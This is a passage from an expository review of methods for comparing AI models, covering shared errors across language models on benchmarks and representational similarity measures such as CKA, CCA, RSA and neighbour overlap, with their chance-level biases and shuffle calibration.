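Written answers aren't chosen from a fixed list, and two answers can mean the same thing in different words. One solution is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes for each text, with similar numbers for similar meanings. But embeddings also reflect style. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census* (2026), a comparison of 105 language models, an embedding measure ranked ernie-4.5 as the clearest outlier in content, but its distance from the other models came from the length and formatting of its answers. When every model had to answer in one word and the researchers counted exact matches, ernie-4.5 was in the more conformist half.

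Restricting answers to one word can change them. When asked to name a painter in one word, the models chose Picasso 59% of the time, but in free replies they most often named Vincent van Gogh first. In most categories with a clear favourite, the answers changed little. For example, when the models were asked to "Name a tree", oak made up 94% of the one-word answers and came first in 95% of the free ones.

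In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compare free text without judging its meaning. They compress two responses separately and then together, and calculate a distance from the compressed sizes. If the responses share patterns, the joint file is only slightly larger than one response compressed alone. Because length and letter frequencies also affect file size, they repeat the procedure with the bytes of each response shuffled and keep only the part of the distance that the shuffled versions do not predict.

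Many APIs also withhold the probabilities of the answers, or report only some of them. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used some APIs that list only the 20 most likely next tokens, and assigned a probability of 0 to any answer option missing from the list. When an API reports no probabilities, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Ding (2026) did this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collecting 50 answers per question and 265,000 in total.

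### Correcting agreement for chance

Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. To separate this from shared mistakes, Geirhos and colleagues score each answer as right or wrong and compute the agreement expected from two independent models with accuracies p₁ and p₂:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

They then use Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters, to express the excess of the observed agreement c_obs as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

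κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually match 88% of the time, κ is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. A negative κ means less agreement than chance would give.

Geirhos and colleagues call this measure error consistency. In their experiments with altered images, image networks were more consistent with one another than people were. The consistency between networks and people was close to zero for line drawings and for images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

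These scores can be based on few observations. The experiment with line drawings used 160 images, so the difference between 88% and 82% is about ten images. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) estimates confidence intervals by resampling the data. It concludes that the gap between humans and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too unstable to distinguish individual models.

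Error consistency also counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues corrected this for multiple-choice questions with a measure they call Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Its observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew an option at random from its own probabilities:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

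where the sum runs over the options o. For the expected agreement, P₁ and P₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. An independent model is assumed to divide the rest evenly among the wrong options, of which a question with n options has n − 1:

c_exp = P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) × average over questions of 1/(n − 1)

CAPA then uses the same formula for κ. If probabilities are unavailable, the researcher assigns 1 to the option the model chose and 0 to the others.

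Suppose the two models with 90% accuracy were answering questions with four options, and were both right on 84% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. Their error consistency is 0.33 whichever wrong answers they gave, but their CAPA is 0.36 if they always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong and 0.14 if they never did.

Two copies of the same model can score 0 on CAPA, so the score does not measure whether models are identical. This happens, for example, if the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong options 0.1 on every question. Answers drawn from the two copies would match 52% of the time, which is also the agreement rate the formula uses for independent models with the same accuracy. The score rises above 0 only if the models favour the same wrong options or are less accurate on the same questions.

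### How often language models share wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used published answers from two leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, run by Stanford University. The last column of the table shows how often wrong answers would match if models chose among the wrong options at random. This rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while those on HELM have four.

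| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM exceeded the random figure. A third dataset, which had no answer options, gave a similar result. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were correlated.

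Kim and colleagues then used regression to find what predicts agreement on errors. On Hugging Face, a shared company added 0.07 to the agreement and a shared base architecture added 0.08, and models of similar size also agreed more. On HELM, a shared company added only 0.02. By the regression's coefficients, when two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on errors is 0.14 higher on HELM and 0.05 higher on Hugging Face. The regressions explained 61% and 34% of the variation between pairs.

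The comparison with random choice assumes that models that err are equally likely to choose any wrong option. If 80% of them chose one wrong option and 10% chose each of two others, two unrelated models that both erred would choose the same one 66% of the time (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), more than the HELM average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct, so accurate models may choose them more often, and that some questions are harder than others.

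### Separating shared error from difficulty and format

In 2026, Fei and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers of 189 language models to 31,554 questions. It estimates each language model's ability, how attractive each answer option is at different levels of ability, and each language model's preference for certain answer positions. Ability estimates based on wrong answers alone had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those based on all answers, so which wrong option a language model picks depends strongly on how capable it is. This could explain part of the agreement between accurate models that Kim and colleagues found, since models of similar ability would pick the same wrong options.

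Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the same two leaderboards. They assumed that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability Φ(aθ + d), where Φ turns any number into a probability, d reflects how easy the question is, and a reflects how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. They then measured how strongly the models' remaining errors were correlated. With d fixed at zero for every question, the correlations were strongly positive. When d could vary between questions, they were much weaker, and some were slightly negative.

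This does not prove that the models err independently, because question difficulty is estimated from the same models' answers. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, those models appeared uncorrelated, and the correlation emerged as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of shared errors. A figure for excess agreement is therefore meaningful only with its baseline and the set of models compared. On Hugging Face, a more detailed analysis found two groups of models that followed developer and model family rather than subject matter, and Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of real shared structure.

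Question format can also produce shared errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models 500 questions four times each, moving the options to new letters every time. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in which questions models got right together depended on the letter of the correct answer and barely on the question itself. Much of this pattern came from one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies when the options were in their original order. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four orders, the remaining pattern was of borderline statistical significance and mainly involved near-duplicate models, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The analysis used only right-or-wrong scores, so it could not detect whether models chose the same wrong option.

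Multiple-choice options can also make different errors look alike. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that models often calculated a wrong value and then picked the nearest option. Two models that calculated different wrong values could therefore pick the same answer.

Open-ended questions avoid this problem, but models still share errors on them. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. The correlation between two models' average errors on each question was 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme values. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than other models.

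Mistakes in the answer key could also make models appear to share an error when they give the same correct answer. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) warns of the same problem in student tests, where many students choosing the same wrong answer may reflect a faulty question rather than a misconception. In the estimation study, removing the questions with suspect answers changed the average error by only about 5%. Shared training text and properties of the questions remain possible explanations, which the study does not separate.

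### Shared mistakes and shared mechanisms

Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for two systems to use the same strategy. They give the example of two sorting methods, Quicksort and Mergesort, which work differently but always return the same list. Networks with different internals can likewise give the same outputs. For trained models, similar errors may not even be necessary, because two networks could process their inputs in the same way but have learned different facts, and so fail on different questions.

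Shared errors extend to what researchers can read from models' activations. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 openly released models judge whether claims were true. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a claim is true. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.25 for their answers and 0.28 for the probes. The shared errors therefore do not arise only when a model turns its activations into an answer. But this is weak evidence for a common mechanism, because each probe uses whatever separates true from false claims in its own model, and claims that are hard for every model would also make the probes' errors correlate.

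Tieman and Markou found that models whose writing has more patterns in common also share more wrong answers. They measured compression distances between 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts, then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. For each pair, they estimated the chance of a shared wrong answer from the other 36 models' answers to the same question, to account for attractive wrong options. The link held on every benchmark, even after they adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but the average correlation between distance and shared errors was modest, at −0.22. They say that outputs cannot identify a unique mechanism, and that the similarity could come from the weights, later training, the prompts or the sampling settings.

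Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of a common origin when two models give the same wrong answer nearly every time. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions (roughly 3,000), and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Separately trained models would be very unlikely to match this closely just because the questions were difficult or some wrong options were attractive. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, but if one was built from the other, it probably inherited some of the other's mechanisms. The average agreement on HELM, 60%, has too many other possible explanations to support that conclusion.

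## Measuring how similar two models' activations are

Two models can make the same mistakes while processing inputs differently, so researchers with access to the models' internals also compare activations. Both models are given the same probe inputs, but their neurons don't correspond, so most measures compare how the inputs relate to each other within each model, for example which inputs produce similar activations.

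### From two models to one score

The researcher chooses n probe inputs, runs both models on them and records the activations of one or more layers. Two language models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so each text's activations must be reduced to a single row of numbers. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 models after averaging the activations over all tokens except padding and special markers. In *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) also tried keeping only the activations of the token that the model's classifier reads, which is a special marker in BERT and the last token in SmolLM2.

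Studies differ in which layers they compare. Wu and Khosla's main results come from each model's second-to-last layer. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) calculates a score for every pair of layers and averages the scores, while other studies report only the highest one.

Before calculating a score, the researcher usually centres the activations by subtracting each neuron's average over the probe inputs. This gives a matrix X for the first model and a matrix Y for the second, each with n rows.

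### Five measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the first model's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible over the probe inputs. It then finds the next-best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until it has p correlations ρᵢ, where p is the width of the narrower layer. The score is their average:

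CCA(X, Y) = (1/p) Σ ρᵢ

A variant called SVCCA first discards directions in which the activations hardly vary. Another, PWCCA, gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a replacement for CCA. Its linear version takes the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives an n × n matrix for each model, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA treats the two matrices as long lists of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between them. The same score follows from the products between neurons:

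CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

where Q is any rotation or reflection, and zeros fill up the narrower matrix if the widths differ. A distance of 0 means a perfect fit.

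Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings with each other and with models. It computes the distance between every pair of inputs within each model, which gives two lists of n(n − 1)/2 distances, and then correlates the lists, usually by rank:

RSA(X, Y) = rank correlation of the distances in X with the distances in Y

The last measure, mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, uses only the closest inputs. For each input i, let N_X(i) be the k inputs with the most similar activations in the first model, and N_Y(i) those in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

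mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

If k is 10 and the models agree on three neighbours for the average input, the score is 0.3.

### Which differences the measures ignore

A measure is invariant to a change in the activations if the change leaves its score the same. All five measures are invariant to reordering the neurons, but only CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map.

| Measure | Any invertible linear map | Rotation | Multiplying all activations by one number |
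|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Linear CKA | Registers | Ignores | Ignores |
| Procrustes distance | Registers | Ignores | Ignores only if the researcher first scales both matrices to the same size |
| RSA | Registers | Ignores with Euclidean or cosine distance | Ignores |
| mKNN | Registers | Ignores with Euclidean or cosine distance | Ignores |

Rotating a model's activations can change the RSA score, depending on the distance used. Many studies use correlation distance, which subtracts each input's average activation over the neurons, and rotation can change that average.

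The same pair of layers can count as identical under one measure and almost unrelated under another. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. A second network is the same except that one neuron's activations are 100 times larger and its outgoing weights are 100 times smaller, a rescaling like the one in the three-input example, so both networks compute the same function. With enough probe inputs, the two layers score 1 under CCA but 0.10 under linear CKA, because the enlarged neuron dominates the dot products.

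This example seems to favour CCA, since the next layer can undo any invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues raise two objections. One is that a measure that ignores invertible linear maps stops working when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are probe inputs. The activations for the different inputs are then normally linearly independent, and an invertible linear map can turn them into any other linearly independent set. Kornblith and colleagues prove that the measure must then give all these representations the same score, whatever the networks have learned. Many layers have thousands of neurons, so a study with a thousand inputs would run into this problem.

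They also object that the amount of variation along a direction carries information. Networks trained from different starting weights had similar directions of largest variation, and training is sensitive to how the activations are scaled. A measure that ignores scale cannot distinguish a pair of networks that agree only in their directions of largest variation from a pair that agree only in their directions of smallest variation.

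Ignoring rotation also causes problems. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) points out that shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way is a kind of rotation, so CKA does not detect it, even though it destroys the spatial structure that an image network needs. CKA may also detect harmless changes that are not rotations, such as removing irrelevant coordinates. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues add that a similarity measure should not ignore rotation when the axes have fixed meanings, as in word representations built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright".

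### How width and depth raise scores by chance

Two unrelated models can reach a similarity score of 0.5, so that score doesn't necessarily mean that two models are moderately similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes this to the width of the layers and the number of layer pairs compared.

The effect of width on linear CKA follows from a short calculation. Suppose both layers have d neurons, and all activations are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Dividing XᵀY by n − 1 gives the sample covariances between the neurons of the two models. The true covariances are all zero, but in a finite sample each one misses zero by a little, and its average square is 1/(n − 1). CKA adds up the squares, so these errors cannot cancel. There are d² of them, so the numerator averages

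d²/(n − 1)

The denominator depends on the covariances within each model. The d(d − 1) covariances between different neurons each contribute 1/(n − 1) on average, and the d variances each contribute 1 + 2/(n − 1). The sum is

d + d(d + 1)/(n − 1)

Dividing the numerator by this sum gives the approximate chance level:

CKA ≈ d/(n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers of width 1,024 score about 0.5, and two unrelated layers of width 4,096 score about 0.8. Lowering the second score to 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs. If a researcher used the same 1,024 inputs to compare small models with each other and then large models with each other, measured similarity would rise with size even if no two models had anything in common. Kornblith and colleagues reported that wider networks learn more similar representations. Chance similarity also raises the scores of wider networks, by an amount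 that depends on the number of inputs.

The effect persists even when two layers are partly similar. Gröger and colleagues analyse two layers that share part of their signal and otherwise contain independent noise. If the shared part makes up half of each neuron's variance, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, but with a fixed number of inputs it approaches 1 as the layers get wider. This happens because, in very wide layers of this kind, the activations for different inputs are nearly perpendicular and about equally long in both models, so the two n × n matrices become almost the same.

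Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. If two models are unrelated and we compare them on n inputs, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in the first model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among that input's k nearest neighbours in the second. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the expected score is about 0.01, whatever the models' widths. Researchers can also use the same k in every comparison, but they can't choose the width of an existing model.

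The Procrustes score rises with width, as CKA does. RSA stays near zero for unrelated models because chance correlations can be negative as well as positive. Average CCA peaks when the width is close to the number of inputs and then falls, while PWCCA approaches its maximum and stays there.

Depth matters when a study reports the best score over all pairs of layers. If unrelated layers exceed some threshold 5% of the time, about 106 of the 2,112 layer pairs of GPT-3 and InceptionV1 would exceed it by chance. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over M pairs of unrelated layers is at most

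μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the chance level for one pair, σ describes how much chance scores vary and C is a constant. The bound grows slowly. Going from two layers per model to 128 raises M from 4 to 16,384 but makes the second term only about 2.6 times larger. The scores of neighbouring layers are also correlated, which reduces the effective number of comparisons. But deeper models are often wider too, so both effects tend to favour large models. Averaging over all pairs, as in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, avoids the inflation from picking the best pair but not the inflation from width.

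### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues measure the chance level of similarity instead of calculating it. They shuffle the rows of one model's activations, which pairs its responses with the other model's responses to different inputs. This removes the correspondence between the models without changing either model's set of activations or their width, so any similarity that remains is due to chance.

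For a single pair of layers, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the observed score s.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y at random and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, for example 200.
3. Sort the 201 scores, including the observed one. For a significance level of 5%, the threshold τ is the 191st from the bottom.
4. Compute the p-value, which is 1 plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s, divided by 201.
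5. Set the calibrated score to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if s is not above τ.

If the observed CKA is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.52, the calibrated score is 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17. Perfect similarity still scores 1.

A study that reports the highest score among many layer pairs has to compare it with the highest scores that arise by chance. In each round, the program shuffles the inputs once, applies that shuffle to every layer of the second model, recomputes the whole grid of scores and keeps only the highest. After 200 rounds, it has 200 chance maxima, and it derives the threshold and p-value from these in the same way. Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the correlations between them. The method also works for any other summary of the grid, as long as the program applies that summary in every round.

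The researchers first tested the procedure on noise. They drew independent activations from Gaussian and heavier-tailed distributions, with 128 to 4,096 inputs and widths from 128 to 2,048. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of width to number of inputs, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero. The procedure detected similarity in no more than 5% of the unrelated pairs, as intended. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength.

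For the depth test, they built pairs of artificial models with between 2 and 128 layers of unrelated noise, each layer eight times as wide as the number of inputs. At that width, the chance level for a single pair of layers is about 0.89 by the formula above. The highest raw CKA still rose with the number of layers, but calibrating that maximum removed the rise. Calibrating each layer pair first and then taking the maximum left some of the inflation in place.

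On real image models with 1,024 photographs, the threshold rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88). The calibrated CKA scores closely matched those from an existing correction that subtracts the bias by formula. That correction applies only to CKA and does not account for choosing the best layer pair. Shuffling is fast for measures based on n × n matrices, because the program can reorder a matrix instead of recomputing it. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA and 52 milliseconds for neighbour overlap.

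The guarantee depends on the inputs being interchangeable. If the probe texts include several passages from each of a few books, a random shuffle breaks up the books as well as the pairs, so the researcher has to use restricted shuffles that keep each book's passages together. A calibrated score above zero also shows only that the two models' activations are related in some way, which could be because both models respond to the length or topic of a text. The method has still changed conclusions about real models, including whether text and image models become more alike as they improve.

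### Benchmarks with a known answer

Calibration sets a measure's zero point but does not test whether the measure detects differences that matter. That test requires pairs of models whose relative similarity is known in advance. Kornblith and colleagues trained several networks with the same architecture from different starting weights, then checked whether each layer scored as most similar to the same layer in the other networks. CKA found the corresponding layers where earlier measures failed.

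ReSi extends this approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two of its six tests use ten models per dataset that differ only in their seeds. A good measure should give lower similarity to pairs that differ more in accuracy or predicted probabilities. Three other tests use groups of models trained on different kinds of data: data with partly random labels, data with artificial clues that gave away the answer, and data with varying amounts of augmentation (altered copies of the training examples). A good measure should give higher similarity to models from the same group than to models from different groups. In the last test, it should give lower similarity to layers of one model the further apart they are.

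The table gives results for two of the architectures. The first number in each cell is for BERT on film reviews and the second is for ResNet18 on photographs. The rows on accuracy, probabilities and layers show correlations with the known differences. The other three rows show how well the measure separated the groups, where 1 is perfect. Jaccard similarity is a form of neighbour overlap.

| Known difference | PWCCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Jaccard |
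|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.33 / −0.02 | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.23 / 0.06 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Predicted probabilities | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Artificial clues | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
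| Distance between layers | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

No measure did well everywhere. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models, even though it did well on every test with ResNet18. Jaccard similarity, which few studies use, was the best overall choice for image models. Scaling the activations to a standard size before comparing them also affected the results. On BERT models trained with random labels, the Procrustes distance scored 0.86 without scaling and 0.49 with it, so the overall size of the activations apparently carried information about how much a model had memorised.

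Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the tests based on accuracy and predicted probabilities. Models that behave identically can differ internally, and a measure that correctly detected such a difference would score lower. The benchmark also ranks measures separately for each architecture, so it does not show how well they compare models of different widths, where the chance level of CKA causes the most trouble.

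Later work has not produced a measure that performs best on every model. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, reran the accuracy test with new measures that combine several layers of each network. The correlation for ordinary CKA ranged from −0.20 for one image model, VGG19, to 0.48 for SmolLM2. Their multi-layer version of CKA reached 0.43 on BERT and 0.58 on SmolLM2, the best results for both, but only 0.17 on ResNet18, below ordinary CKA. They chose different layers for different tests when using the new measures, but used only the last layer for the existing ones. Each correlation is based on 45 pairs drawn from just ten models.

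Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, asked whether a measure can tell families of models apart. They compared 35 image models, all trained on ImageNet, and grouped them by architecture and by whether their training used labels. For each measure, they calculated d′, which is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

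| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching (pairs up individual neurons) | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression from one model to the other | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the measures that fit a map between two models, those that allow more flexible maps separate the families less well. Different families may contain much the same information in a form that a linear map can extract, and if so, a low d′ is the right result. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the low d′ comes from shared solutions, the common task or flaws in the measures. They also compared brain recordings but left out SVCCA and PWCCA, whose scores were too high because the recordings had so many measurement points relative to the number of images.

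### How the choice of inputs changes the result

All of these measures require someone to choose a set of inputs. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) measured how much this choice matters, using vowels because their correct arrangement is known. The frequencies of two vocal tract resonances give each vowel a position on a plane, and software can calculate both from a recording without using any of the models under study. For 15 languages, they averaged each model's activations over all instances of each vowel, then used RSA to compare the distances between these averages with the distances between the vowels on the plane.

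Speech and audio models had a median score of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for simple spectral descriptions of the sound, which involve no learning. Networks with random weights scored 0.50, so the trained models' advantage of 0.0545 over the spectral descriptions was small compared with the range of possible scores. Choosing different vowels, while keeping their number the same, changed this advantage by 0.146 on average. Increasing the number of vowels from five to 28 changed it by only 0.005. These choices changed the rankings of the languages but not those of the models.

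The choice of measure had less influence here. RSA, CKA and Procrustes all showed a similar advantage for the trained models once the researchers had rescaled each measure to run from the score of random networks to that of a perfect match. The study compared at most a few dozen categories, so each one had a large effect on the score. With thousands of texts or images, swapping a few would change the score less, but a bias in the whole collection would remain.

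Wu and Khosla found that the result also depends on whether the inputs are close together or far apart. They modified RSA so that it could give more weight to pairs of inputs with similar activations. Over all pairs of web texts, their language models had an average score of about 0.53. When they counted only each text's nearest neighbours (the closest 0.5% of texts), the average was about 0.10. The models therefore agreed much more on the broad layout, such as which topics are far apart, than on the order of distances among similar texts. Part of the drop may be statistical, because distances between close neighbours vary little, so small errors can change their order.

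### Which features agree, and whether the models use them

A similarity score does not identify the features behind it. Suppose two layers each have 100 independent directions and share only one, which has 100 times the variance of each of the others. With enough inputs, linear CKA is 0.99 and average CCA is 0.01. A researcher could not tell from either score what the shared direction represents, which might be a text's topic, length or language.

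Changing the inputs in controlled ways can help show which kinds of information the agreement between two models depends on. Wu and Khosla computed the distances between ordinary sentences in one model, and the distances between ordinary and altered sentences in the other. If an alteration lowers the RSA score, the agreement is sensitive to the property that changed. Among the alterations that kept most of the words, changes to logical scope (what a word like "not" or "every" applies to) lowered the score the most, more than changes to sentence structure, who did what to whom, or the order of ideas. In a separate comparison, the models agreed less on sentences with the same grammatical form (0.33) than on a mixed set (0.48). These results do not identify a particular feature in either model.

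The scores also don't show whether a model uses what its activations contain. All five formulas take only activations, so a direction that later layers ignore counts as much as an equally large one that determines the answer. Two models could score as more similar because both register the length of a text, even if neither uses it. Conversely, Khaous and Wisniewski cite work by Davari and colleagues (2023), who moved CKA to arbitrary values with hardly any change in what the network computed. To find out whether a shared direction matters, a researcher has to alter it in each model and see whether the outputs change.

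## What changes when the training data, task or modality differs

When two models are trained on different domains, a probe input that is typical for one may be rare or absent in the other's training data. For example, if a researcher shows chest X-rays to two image networks, one trained on X-rays and the other on holiday photographs, a low similarity score may mean that the networks work differently. But they may also work in much the same way, except that the second never learned to distinguish one X-ray from another. Using holiday photographs instead would create the same problem for the first network.

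### Inputs that a model has rarely seen

Word frequency affects the score even when both models process ordinary English. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared language models with text-embedding models. They sorted common English words by frequency and measured neighbour overlap within groups of 500. The models agreed less on rarer words, and the loss of overlap grew roughly in proportion to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. Statistical error scales the same way with the number of observations, so an average based on a hundredth of the data has ten times the error.

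Bangachev and colleagues therefore suggest that each model places rare words imprecisely because it has seen too few examples of them. The pattern remained when they used only words that form a single token in every model, or only one part of speech. Under this explanation, two models could get low similarity scores on rare inputs because each makes its own random errors, even if they process language in the same way.

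Unfamiliar inputs can also raise a similarity score. If neither of two networks has learned anything about X-rays, both may respond to little more than the brightness of each image, which would make their activations similar. It therefore helps to check how well each model does its own task on the probe inputs, and to report scores separately for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores for small language models on texts from collections that both models, only one or neither had trained on.

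### What pairing images with captions hides

Researchers who compare a text model with an image model by pairing captions with photographs treat each photograph and its caption as the same input, although a photograph has many valid descriptions and a caption fits many photographs. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) examined a widely used set of 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia in which each image effectively has one caption. Neighbour overlap fell when they allowed several valid matches per item. They see this as a limitation of the measure, since it works best on one-to-one pairings, which real collections lack.

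A small collection also hides disagreement about detail. With only 1,024 pairs, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models will pick it. In a collection of millions, the image model may pick a car photographed from the same angle while the text model picks a caption about the same make of car, so their choices don't match even though both are reasonable.

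Koepke and colleagues measured the effect by keeping the 1,024 items as queries and enlarging the collection from which the neighbours came. They compared DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, with the language model OpenLLaMA. The models' overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in the small collection to 0.008 in one of 15 million captioned web images. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These scores are still far above chance, but two identical representations would share all their neighbours in a collection of any size. Pairs of models of the same modality kept a stable overlap as the collection grew, so the larger number of candidates does not fully explain the drop.

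The overlap between the text and image models also remained stable when the number of neighbours was set at 1% of the collection. The models therefore agree on broad groupings, such as which pictures show vehicles, but disagree on the arrangement within each group.

The similarity between vision and language models also depends on which photographs are used to compare them. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) sorted images by how closely several vision models agreed on them. The similarity was up to twice as high on the images with the closest agreement as on other images.

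### Why public models make poor experiments

To find out whether training data affects a model's representations, one would ideally train many models that differ only in their data. Large models are too expensive for this, so most studies compare models that companies and universities have already released. Those models differ in several ways at once. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, collected 64 vision models with three types of training objective:

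- Supervised models learn to predict category labels that people have assigned to images.
- Self-supervised models learn from images alone, for example by filling in hidden parts.
- Image-text models learn to match images with their captions.

In this collection of models, only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled dataset, was supervised. Any difference between these two groups could therefore come from the data or the training objective, and adding more released models of the same types would not show which.

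Overlapping training data complicates comparisons between language models. Li and colleagues point out that GPT, Llama, PaLM and several other model families were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Two language models from different companies may be similar because they were trained on many of the same pages.

Statistical adjustment can only partly separate the effects of differences between models. Bangachev and colleagues computed 30 representations with text, image and image-text models, then used regression to predict the similarity of each of the 435 pairs from properties such as size, depth, release year and amount of training data. Similarity rose with the amount of training data for whichever model in the pair had less, and with the release year of the older model. But release year is only a proxy for many changes in how developers build models, and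 the amount of data may be one too.

### How the training objective affects vision models

Ciernik and colleagues tried to separate these factors by asking how far the relations between models depend on the probe images. Two models may look alike on photographs of animals and different on medical scans. The researchers used 23 image datasets, including everyday objects, flowers, aircraft, textures and tissue samples. On each dataset, they calculated linear CKA for every pair of models, which gives a list of 2,016 scores for 64 models. They then correlated the lists from two datasets A and B:

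consistency(A, B) = correlation, over all model pairs (f, g), of CKA_A(f, g) with CKA_B(f, g)

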